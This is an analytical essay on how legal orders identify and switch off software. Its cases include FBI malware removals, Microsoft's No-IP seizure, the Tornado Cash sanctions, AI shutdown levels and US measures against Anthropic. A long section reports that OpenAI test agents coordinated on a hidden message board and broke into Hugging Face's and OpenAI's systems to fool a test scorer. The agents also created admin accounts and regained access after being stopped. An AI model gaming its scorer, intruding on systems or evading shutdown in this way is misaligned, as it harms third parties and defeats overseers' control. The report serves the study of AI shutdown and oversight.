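PlugX is malware that lets hackers steal files from Windows computers. One variant, which spreads through USB sticks, belonged to a group known as Mustang Panda, and the FBI believes the Chinese government paid the group for it. Every copy of the variant contacted the same server. French police gained access to that server, and Sekoia.io, a French security company, had found that it could be used to send a command that makes the malware delete itself. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*, the command deletes the malware's files and the settings that start it, stops the program, then removes the program and its folder.

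| | Exchange web shells | PlugX |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Shells on a list of file paths | One variant of the malware, on any US computer that contacted its server |
| Measure | Copy the shell, then delete it | Ask for the computer's internet address, then send the self-delete command |
| Other content on the computer | No copying | No copying |
| Time limit | 14 days | 14 days, in each of nine warrants |
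| Notice to owners | E-mail from the FBI, or through the internet provider | Through the internet provider, plus a public announcement |
| Latest date requested for notice | 9 May 2021 | 11 January 2025 |
| Computers cleaned | Hundreds | About 4,258 computers and networks |

The FBI learned of each PlugX computer only when that computer contacted the server, so the warrant gave a test instead of a list. Unlike the invented police unit's shift from pursuing one server to pursuing a capability, this test left the agents almost nothing to interpret. It covered only computers that contacted that server, and the command worked only on the malware. The agents would have needed another warrant to go after a different program or the laptop of someone who knew the hackers.

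The first warrant dates from 28 August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025, according to the Justice Department. When the FBI applied for the ninth warrant, it told the judge that by 17 December it had sent the command to thousands of internet addresses and was still cleaning computers at a steady rate.

The operation probably ended before the malware had disappeared. At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, about ten times the number of computers and networks cleaned. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one computer can use several addresses over time. But any computer that stayed offline throughout the operation would have missed the command, and the command did not clean infected USB sticks.

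### Owners who had no say

The FBI asked neither group of owners for permission. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* stressed that agents had acted without informing the Exchange owners or obtaining their consent. The FBI said that advance notice might have led the hackers to change the shells, and that most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove them because the shells were hard to find or the owners lacked the skill. TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* reported that the FBI gave the same reason for not notifying owners in advance in the PlugX case, that the hackers might have made changes in response.

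These are good reasons for secrecy while an operation is running, but an owner whose computer the FBI cleaned in early September 2024 would apparently have heard nothing until January. The operation could also cause damage, because a command that works in a test may fail on an old or unusual machine. A hospital or factory that would rather have handled the problem itself had no way to refuse. The Justice Department's announcements mention no damage, but the department was reporting on its own operations.

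A less obvious problem is that the FBI uses Rule 41, a rule for gathering evidence, to repair computers. The rule allows agents to search computers and to "seize or copy" information. The FBI treats malware as evidence and as an instrument of crime, so that removing it counts as a seizure. In the Exchange case agents at least kept a copy of each shell, but the steps listed in the PlugX warrant only delete the malware. TechTarget calls such removals common practice, and this use of the rule is close to what Koops means by function creep. Judges approved every operation, so the agents did not exceed their authority, but it would be better if Congress decided openly whether the police should have the power to repair computers and what limits that power needs.

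### Microsoft and the No-IP domains

The largest disruption came from a company's civil case involving No-IP, a service run by the Nevada firm Vitalwerks. No-IP gives customers a fixed internet name for a computer whose address keeps changing. People use it to reach a security camera or a server at home. Criminals also used it so that infected computers could always find them.

In June 2014 Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for control of more than twenty No-IP domains, which No-IP's customers shared as the endings of their internet names. It sued Vitalwerks, the company that runs No-IP, and two men abroad whom it accused of creating and spreading malware. The court granted a temporary order *ex parte* (without hearing the other side). Vitalwerks learned of the case when Microsoft took over the domains on 30 June.

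Microsoft had identified about 18,000 malicious names and planned to block only those, passing on all other traffic. The filtering failed, and by No-IP's count around four million names stopped working. Microsoft blamed a technical error, while No-IP said that Microsoft's servers could not handle the number of requests. No-IP also complained that Microsoft had never contacted it, and said that if Microsoft had, No-IP would have acted against the malicious names at once.

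Microsoft returned the domains within days, and the two companies settled on 9 July. Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not been knowingly involved with the malware. They agreed to disable the malicious names permanently, which Microsoft could probably have achieved by contacting Vitalwerks directly.

The FBI's warrants were also ex parte, but the owners of infected computers lost little by their absence because the agents used a tested command that affected only the malware. Microsoft's method sent the traffic of every customer on those domains through a system that had never carried it. The control that failed was therefore the duty to choose the least restrictive measure, although the missing hearing removed the best chance of noticing the failure. The judge had no independent way to know how much traffic the filter would have to carry, whereas Vitalwerks handled that traffic every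 day.

The secrecy was also broader than necessary. American courts may issue temporary orders without notice when waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. Secrecy made sense for the two suspects, who could have moved their malware after a warning, but much less sense for an American company with an office and a reputation to protect.

### Sanctions on a program without an owner

No-IP could at least restore its customers' hostnames because someone controlled the domains, whereas Tornado Cash was designed so that no one would control its central part.

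Cryptocurrencies such as ether record every transfer on a public ledger, the *blockchain*, so anyone who learns which address is yours can trace your payments. Tornado Cash is a *mixer*, which makes this tracing harder. A user puts 100 ether, for example, into a pool with other people's deposits, receives a secret key, and later withdraws the same amount to a new address. Outsiders cannot easily tell which deposit funded which withdrawal. *Smart contracts*, programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when someone uses them, handle every deposit and withdrawal. In 2020, in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants, the developers gave up their ability to change the pools. At least twenty contracts became immutable, so nobody can alter or remove them.

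In August 2022 the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, including its website and 37 smart contracts. Americans could no longer use the service without a licence. A revised listing in November covered 53 blockchain addresses. The Treasury relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

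The Treasury had strong reasons to sanction the mixer. The Lazarus Group, a team of hackers linked to North Korea, had stolen almost a billion dollars in cryptocurrency, and existing sanctions on the group had not stopped it. More than 65 percent of North Korea's illicit cryptocurrency went through mixers in 2021, up from 21 percent two years earlier, and the regime used laundered money to fund its missiles and weapons of mass destruction. One person's deposit in an empty pool is easy to trace, so honest users helped to hide the thieves' money, whether they wanted to or not. Driving those users away could make the service less useful to North Korea. The Treasury offered licences to people with money stuck in the pools and let the public keep studying the code.

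Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury over its sanctions on the software. Tyler Almeida had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him. Kevin Vitale had begun using it after someone connected his cryptocurrency to his home address. The users argued that the Treasury could sanction the criminals who abused the software but not the software itself. The sanctions also did not stop the pools from running, so North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money, while people who obeyed American law had to stop using the pools.

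### What the Fifth Circuit decided

A district court in Texas ruled for the Treasury, but the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit reversed in November 2024. Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, wrote for the three judges that property must be something a person can own, and that owners can normally exclude others from what they own. The court held that the immutable pools were not property, because nobody can exclude anyone from them, and that the Treasury therefore had no power to block them.

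The Treasury relied on its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett answered that a contract needs at least two parties, and that an immutable smart contract has no one behind it who can agree to anything. The district court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes an offer to every passer-by, but a vending machine has an owner who can restock or unplug it. Willett also reasoned that the pools are not services, because services involve human effort and the pools are tools that people use.

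The Treasury's best argument was probably that Tornado Cash profited from the pools much as a company profits from a patent. After the pools became immutable, the developers announced an organisation in which holders of a token called TORN could vote on some features. Some holders could also earn fees from *relayers*, intermediaries who help users withdraw without leaving a trace. Willett replied that a patent, unlike the pools, has an owner, and that the fees came from a separate, changeable contract that users could avoid. He left open whether Tornado Cash was an "entity" that the Treasury could sanction at all.

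On this reading, the sanctions were overbroad, but they were not an example of scope creep. Willett acknowledged that leaving uncontrollable technology beyond the reach of sanctions has real downsides, but he left it to Congress to amend the statute, which predates the modern internet.

BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash*, a law firm's analysis, says the court's reasoning would probably not protect the many similar projects that keep some control over their software. Bloomberg Law's *'Smart Contracts' Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* warns that developers who make their contracts upgradeable may bring them back within the Treasury's reach. This gives developers an awkward incentive to give up the ability to stop criminals, because giving it up may spare their software from sanctions.

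The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *The Tornado Cash Trial Is Not Over Yet*. The following month, the district court barred the Treasury from enforcing the old listing. Roman Semenov, one of the developers, stayed on the sanctions list under his own name.

### The developers on trial

American prosecutors charged Semenov and another developer, Roman Storm, in 2023. In August 2025 a jury in New York convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions.

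The prosecutors accuse Storm of much more than writing code. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* (2026) reports that they accuse him of maintaining and updating the service and collecting millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it. According to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* (2026), they also allege that he helped criminals hide more than $1 billion, including hundreds of millions that the Lazarus Group was involved in stealing from a network called Ronin. If they can prove this, the accusation is fairly ordinary, since a banker who knowingly kept an account open for the same thieves would also expect to stand trial.

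Storm's lawyers reply that knowing about misuse does not prove criminal intent, and that ordinary people also used the software he maintained. At a hearing on 9 April 2026, Judge Katherine Polk Failla asked whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. The prosecutor said no, but suggested that maintaining it could be. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* (2026) reports that a prosecutor also implied that people whose money had mixed with criminals' money might be liable. That reasoning would extend the threat of liability from Storm to everyone who had used a pool, including Almeida.

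Failla did not rule at the hearing. Storm remained free on bail with one conviction, which she could still overturn, and prosecutors had asked to retry him on the other two charges between 5 and 12 October 2026. That request seems to conflict with Justice Department policy. After the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a senior department official, had said that writing code without bad intent is not a crime, and that the department would not approve new prosecutions over truly decentralised software that only automates transfers between users.

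A Dutch court took a harsher view of a third developer, Alexey Pertsev. In May 2024 it convicted him of laundering $2.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. He has appealed. The judge called Tornado Cash a tool intended for criminals "by its nature and design", while the Fifth Circuit, which was deciding a different legal question, described both lawful and criminal uses.

Neither a criminal trial nor a sanctions listing switches off the pools. A trial is slower, but it has limits that the listing lacked. Prosecutors must prove what one defendant did and knew, and he can answer them in court. The sanctions affected every American user at once, and the six who objected had to sue.

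### Files, militias and people

Software is easier to identify precisely than the members of a militia. The FBI could identify a web shell by its file path and test the delete command on its own server, but commanders trying to arrest Aidid had no equivalent test. Deleting a file also has a clear end, and it doesn't lead relatives to take up arms, as an arrest can.

Software is harder to isolate, though. The web shells sat on other people's servers, and the malicious No-IP names shared their domains with millions of harmless ones. Copies may also survive in places that no order reaches, as may copies of AI models whose weights have left their developer's control. Nobody can order the Tornado Cash pools to stop, whereas a faction leader can order a ceasefire. The authorities can still act against the people who wrote the software, maintain it or use it, but they need evidence about those people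 as well as proof that the software is dangerous.

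## What would an order to shut down an AI system switch off?

When the FBI deleted web shells, it knew from a file path both what to delete and where to find it. Someone ordering the shutdown of an AI system has to choose the level at which to stop it, and then describe that target well enough for the person carrying out the order to stop the right thing.

### Where to stop a system

Feldgoise and colleagues, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared the possible switches in November 2026. They call whoever has technical control of a switch its *intervention owner*, who may not be the system's developer. Owners can often act narrowly or broadly. A network operator can block one internet address or cut the connections between many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. The other levels offer a similar range.

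| Level | Who holds the switch | Narrow action | Broad action | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | The data-centre operator, or the manufacturer if it has built in a remote lock | Disconnect one chip | Lock every chip of one type | Anyone whose work runs on the same chips |
| Data centre | The building's owner, the cloud company or the power supplier | Switch off one customer's machines | Cut power to the site | Every tenant, including those who use no AI |
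| Network | Internet providers and the operators of company networks | Block one address | Disconnect a region | Everyone behind the blocked addresses |
| Model | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | Withdraw one version | Withdraw a whole family of models | All customers, and the users of products built on the model |
| Account | The company that sells access | Cancel one access key | Suspend an entire customer company | The customer's staff and its own customers |
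| Agent | Whoever runs the program that connects the model to its tools | End one task | Stop every agent of one kind | People waiting for the agents to finish |

A narrow action can fail to stop an AI system. Chips fail regularly in a large data centre, so the software that manages them usually moves a job from a failed chip to a healthy one. If the operator disconnected a single chip without cancelling the job, the agent might be running again within minutes. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists stronger chip-level controls, including kill switches and limits on the connections between chips. Limiting the connections would leave each chip working but make it much harder to combine thousands of them to train a large model. It would do little to stop a trained model that needs only a few chips to run.

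A developer can withdraw a model from its own service quickly, but it may not know who depends on the model, because many customers build it into products they sell to others. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, an interviewee warns that large companies do not always know where their vendors' products use AI. After the American order of June 2026 took Anthropic's two newest models offline, NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* advised businesses to treat such shutdowns as a foreseeable risk. NEPIC, an association of chemical and other process companies in north-east England, suggested using AI in critical processes only where losing it would have no serious consequences, and considering older models, which a government has less reason to switch off.

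Commercial kill switches for agents work mostly at the account and agent levels, where fewer bystanders lose service. If a company gives each agent its own login, an administrator can end the agent's program and cancel that login without disturbing anyone else. If the agent uses an employee's password, cancelling that password locks out the employee too. The method also works only if the agent is running where the company thinks it is and has only the logins the company gave it. Axios notes that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

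The right switch therefore depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model through a paid account, Feldgoise and colleagues think that blocking the criminal's address or restricting their access could be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader switches, whose owners would have to coordinate. Before issuing an order, officials would need to know where the incident originates, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that switch, and how to verify the result.

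### Why a model is hard to identify

A judge's order could identify a set of model weights by its *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents, much as the FBI's warrant listed file paths. But changing a single number in the weights produces a different hash, and people often change the numbers, for instance by rounding them so that a model fits on cheaper hardware. The rounded model behaves almost like the original, but nobody could recognise it by its hash.

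*Fine-tuning* changes a model's behaviour by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which alters its weights. It can remove safeguards, or turn a general model into a harmless tool for sorting invoices. In *distillation*, a developer trains a second model to imitate the first model's answers. The second model may be much smaller and have entirely different weights, but still have learned the skill that worried the regulator. No technical test determines when a fine-tuned or distilled model has become a different model, so whoever drafts the order has to decide.

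Two instances of an AI system can run on the same weights but behave differently because their instructions, tools and safeguards differ. One may be answering schoolchildren's questions while the other breaks into a server. An order to end only the second instance may be too narrow, because the operator's software can immediately start another from the same weights. Withdrawing the weights would stop the harmless instance too.

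A developer cannot shut down downloaded copies of its published weights, just as Tornado Cash's developers could not shut down its pools. The pools were out of their control because nobody owned them. Every computer with a copy of a model does have an owner who could obey an order, but nobody has a list of those owners.

An agent may also depend on files it has stored in somebody else's account or programs it runs on a server it has broken into. Those programs may keep running after the agent has stopped. An order that covers only the developer's equipment leaves the files and programs in place.

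### Ways to describe the target

An order that identifies its target by *model name* is easy to understand, and the developer knows which service to withdraw. But one name can cover several versions, and the order would also stop instances whose safeguards make them fairly harmless. It would miss a fine-tuned copy that someone else has released under another name.

An order that names the *developer* goes to a company with an office and lawyers. It covers every model the company runs, including those unrelated to the incident, but not copies held by anyone else. Because the target has shifted from a capability to an organisation, the order would need evidence that the company itself was dangerous or unable to stop the model.

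*Training compute*, the number of calculations used to train a model, has the advantage that developers can estimate it before the model exists. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would mainly have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training, and also stopping the model and all its derivatives where the developer controlled them.

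The definition dealt sensibly with two of the problems of identity. It counted unmodified copies and copies with limited fine-tuning as derivatives, so a developer could not escape the duty by making small changes. It covered only copies under the developer's control, so nobody had to recall published weights, but copies outside that control could keep running. A distilled model would apparently have fallen outside the definition, because it is not a copy. The bill left each developer to describe in its safety plan when it would use the switch, but required it to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Newsom objected that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could overlook smaller, specialised ones that were just as dangerous.

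An order that targets a *capability* comes closer to the actual danger. *Technical Requirements* suggests measurable thresholds, such as the ability to replicate autonomously, that would trigger a response such as halting development. Such a threshold catches a small model that a compute threshold would miss, but it also catches models that could do harm and never have. It also depends on tests, and a model may fail a test because the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools, then pass when someone else tries harder.

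An order could define its target by *behaviour*, such as breaking into other companies' servers. This singles out the system doing harm, but someone must first notice the behaviour and work out who is responsible. The order could also cover a security company whose agents attack a client's servers with the client's permission, and it misses an idle copy of the harmful system that would later do the same.

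The most precise way for an order to identify its target is usually by account, because the company that runs the account can find and lock it. But if an agent has stolen the login, locking the account locks out the person it was stolen from, and the agent may have other logins.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. The test, ExploitGym, used 898 tasks to measure how well the models could attack software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone.

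*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. The investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they examined and could remove confidential information from their report.

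The agents were trying to get a passing score. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

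If a regulator had been able to order a shutdown when Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it could have described the system's behaviour, but nobody would have known that the order was addressed to them. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face blamed an autonomous agent system but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI did not know either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data, and it did not connect the break-in to its own model until 20 July.

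With everything that the investigators later learned, the regulator could have chosen among several targets on the afternoon of 11 July.

| Target named | What it would have cost | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| The 700 attackers | Their test runs, and days of tracing | Other agents that could read the same messages and take over |
| All 1,200 on the board | About 500 more test runs | Agents that had yet to find the board |
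| The research model | Internal research by a small number of staff | The GPT-5.6 Sol agents |
| Both models | The research, and service to every GPT-5.6 Sol customer | Other models that could use what the attackers left behind |
| ExploitGym | Tens of thousands of test runs, most of them uninvolved | Programs and stolen logins outside the test, and similar behaviour in training |
| The computing cluster | Unrelated research on the same machines | Accounts and machines at other companies |

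The order that sounds most precise would name the 700 agents, and nobody had a list of them. The agents chose their own names on the board, and one accidentally impersonated another. The investigators were at first unsure whether each name belonged to a single agent, and could confirm it only on their third visit, when they had fuller records. Any list would also have gone out of date quickly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined in.

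An unplanned event gives some idea of what stopping individual agents would have achieved. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators' software had classed as the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended them. The attack slowed sharply, partly because it had produced little of use for fooling the scorer. But the remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, and another group later rediscovered the board. Agents could also replace each other. Early on, the agent that started the board had passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget so that the newcomer could take over.

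An order naming all 1,200 would have avoided the need to sort attackers from the rest, but it would also have covered agents that took no part. The LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation* quotes one that refused because it considered another agent's activity malicious. Since these were test runs, stopping an innocent agent would have done little harm. On a commercial service, the same agents might have been working for hundreds of customers. The order would then resemble day 19 of the police unit's operation, when contact with a suspect became enough to lock somebody's account.

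An order naming GPT-5.6 Sol would have done the most harm to outsiders for the smallest gain. The model accounted for about one in twenty attackers, and its customers were using a version that still had the safeguards OpenAI had switched off for the test. An order naming only the research model would have stopped most of the attackers without affecting those customers. But it would have left the GPT-5.6 Sol agents running, and they had access to the same board. One of them independently ran code on a Hugging Face server.

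The best target on 11 July was probably ExploitGym. All or nearly all the attackers had started with its tasks, so OpenAI could have stopped them without knowing their names or which model each one used. No customer would have lost service, but OpenAI would have lost test results of the kind it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. The order would also have had to cover the programs the agents had installed on Hugging Face's servers and the outside accounts they were using.

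One of these was an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running on rented machines. The agents had taken it over as a base for the attack. An order against Modal would have affected its other customers, although Modal's own platform was never compromised. Hugging Face instead cancelled the stolen logins and asked Modal to shut the agents out of that one application, without knowing whose agents they were. This ended the attack on Hugging Face but left the agents running. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they spent the next six days attacking OpenAI's own networks.

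### What OpenAI switched off

OpenAI had tried a narrower measure before the attack. On 27 June, a security alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised staff that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff took down and rebuilt the shared software service that agents had been using to communicate, which happened to erase their message board. The tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents, which still had impossible tasks and the same reasons to cheat, had a new board.

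After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs and then blocked the test from running. Early on 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 file repositories the agents had used for messages. Staff also began rebuilding the compromised cluster and temporarily cut all outgoing network access from that research environment, including for jobs unrelated to the attack.

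OpenAI then turned from the test to the model itself. By 23 July staff had reported that every job using that family of research models was shut down, and had locked away the weights. Two days later the company stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack and the models derived from it. It also delayed its most advanced training runs. On 29 July it shut down another *checkpoint* (a saved version of a model's weights) from the same family that had received little traffic.

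OpenAI owned the models, the computers and the records, but it still missed a version for six days after the family was supposed to be off. A regulator who had accepted the report of 23 July would have closed the case too early.

OpenAI took a big step when it extended the shutdown from one test to a whole model, but it had new evidence for doing so. Its review of past training found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them during a training run that contributed to the research model. The same behaviour might therefore have appeared in a test unrelated to ExploitGym. An official who wants to widen an order in the same way should first have to present similar evidence.

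On 19 July, agents running on an internal model other than the two named in the attack found material that the attackers had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. An order limited to those two models would not have covered these agents. The incident is a good reason to remove what agents leave behind, but a weak reason to ban every model that might find it.

GPT-5.6 Sol remained available to customers. OpenAI says that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI produced this result itself and had an interest in keeping its product on sale. Wijk and colleagues thought it likely that the filters OpenAI had disabled for the test would have blocked many of the attackers' actions, but they did not investigate this.

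OpenAI is now building a tool to stop test runs across the company by type of job, type of agent or task. With such a tool, staff could have ended every ExploitGym run on 11 July, but they would still have needed a reason to use it. The first alert that led them to act on the whole test came eight days later. OpenAI has since introduced a monitoring system that reads the agents' written reasoning, and claims it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

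### When nobody can find the system

OpenAI could eventually find its agents because they were running on its own computers. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, considers an AI that has spread worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It examines three responses that a country could in principle carry out quickly and alone: shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and deploying a specialised AI against the rogue one. None is certain to work, and all three carry a serious risk of collateral damage.

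A government could try to shut down the internet by interfering with the protocols that separate networks use to exchange traffic. 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*, a news account of the study, reports that the vast number of cables and alternative routes could make this practically impossible. A partial shutdown could disconnect hospitals, banks and the officials managing the crisis, while copies of the AI kept running on both sides of the break.

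The nuclear explosion would produce an *electromagnetic pulse*, a burst of energy that can damage electrical equipment over a wide area. In 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb about 250 miles above the Pacific, and the pulse put out street lights in Hawaii, some 900 miles away. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres would also threaten power grids and water supplies. Copies of the AI in shielded buildings or on other continents could survive it.

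A specialised AI that hunted down the rogue one would be more selective, if it could recognise its target. It would face all the problems of identifying a model and would probably have to enter strangers' computers to search for it. When the FBI entered strangers' computers, it used a tested command and a description that a judge had approved. A hunting AI would have to make many of the decisions about what to look for and what command to run itself, and its operators could lose control of it too.

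The internet shutdown and the pulse would target whatever network or territory the AI might be in, rather than the AI itself. An order to use them would therefore lack particularity, and the damage would depend on how large an area the government chose. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes between incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly and those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI has fewer systems to attack. A government would need to know which kind of incident it faced before using one of Vermeer's options, because great damage might be worth accepting to regain control but would achieve little if control could not be regained.

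Whoever gives the order would also need to know whose system it is. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue agents, participants playing senior American security officials had to advise the president on a response. Attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. In the Hugging Face case, attribution took four days from the public announcement, even though the company that found the answer had the agents' records on its own computers.

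## What did the US government's 2026 measures against Anthropic target?

The US government acted twice in 2026 against Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes Claude. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a *supply chain risk*, a label that allows it to keep a supplier's products out of military contracts. In June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from the company's two newest models. In both cases the government knew whose models it was dealing with, and no AI system had escaped its operator's control. Although the measures named a company and two models, there is serious disagreement about what each was really aimed at.

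### The contract behind the designation

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic later supplied a special version, Claude Gov. Its usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", roughly the use of weapons that kill without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Judge Rita Lin found in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of preventing a forbidden use. The Pentagon raised no security concern at the time. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

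That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military operations. Both positions are reasonable, and a customer and a supplier who disagree like this usually stop doing business. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another company's model.

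Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wanted more than a change of supplier. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats conflicted, since a company too risky to buy from would not also be essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

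### Four measures in five days

| Date | Measure | Who had to act | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Post by President Trump on Truth Social | Every federal agency | Stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some |
| 27 February | Post by Hegseth on X | Every contractor, supplier or partner of the US military | End all commercial activity with Anthropic |
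| 3 March | Designation under section 3252 of Title 10, the military part of the US Code | Pentagon buyers and their contractors | Keep Anthropic out of contracts for national security systems |
| 3 March | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Pentagon buyers and their contractors | Keep Anthropic's products out of the department's supply chain |

Neither post cited a statute. Hegseth's post would have barred a company from selling boots to the army if the company used Claude to answer customers' questions.

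The government announced its widest measures on the first day and its lawyers narrowed them afterwards, the reverse of scope creep, in which a narrow mandate widens over time. The *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin's first major order in the case, describes the hearing of 24 March, at which the government's lawyer agreed that Hegseth's ban on commercial activity had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When Lin asked why Hegseth had announced it, the lawyer answered, "I don't know." He also accepted that contractors could go on using Claude for other customers, and could use it to write software for a national security system under a general licence. But the government would not agree to an injunction against the ban, because the Pentagon was "continuing to assess the situation".

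By then many people had acted on the wide version. Three civilian agencies, the Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs, had cut off Claude on the president's instruction. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the possible consequences of dealing with the company. An announcement by an official with enough power over contracts can have most of the effect of an order while giving a court less to strike down.

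### What the two statutes were written to stop

Congress wrote section 3252 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The section defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of adversaries. According to Lin, no government had ever applied the supply chain risk label to an American company.

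A contractor can normally contest a ban before it is imposed. Section 3252 removes that protection, presumably because most saboteurs are foreigners with no right to a hearing. It instead requires the secretary to consult procurement officials, determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available, and explain the decision to congressional committees. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary responsible for intelligence.

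The 2018 act also covers the risk of sabotage and manipulation, but by "any person". A court later decided one of the two cases on this difference in wording.

### From backdoors to trust

The government's whole written justification was a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after the posts. Its author was Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude, which the military depended on, or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also warned that the model could "drift" as the company added new data, and that it might contain backdoors.

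Anthropic produced evidence that it had no such switch. Once the military has installed a Claude model, the model does not change by itself, and the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies must test any new version before it replaces the old one entirely. The government offered no contrary evidence. By August it had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, meaning one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

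The remaining question was whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic. The Pentagon's lawyers now argued that the company could secretly change a model before delivery to make it follow Anthropic's moral views. This argument is better than the one about backdoors, because training largely determines which requests a model refuses, and a test may miss a refusal that happens only in unusual circumstances. Thayer (2026) defends the designation on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for commanders when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

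But every developer trains its models before delivery, so the government had to explain what was different about Anthropic. Michael's memorandum gave four reasons why the risk had grown: Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, it wanted an "approval role" in operations, it had become hostile "through the press", and one of its executives had questioned a military use of Claude. The "approval role" was Anthropic's offer to let the Pentagon telephone to ask for an exception to one of the two limits.

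The designation targeted Anthropic as an organisation. All four reasons concern the company's behaviour, and none describes a capability unique to Claude. The designation also covered the products of Anthropic's subsidiaries and affiliates, without distinguishing between models.

### The ruling in California

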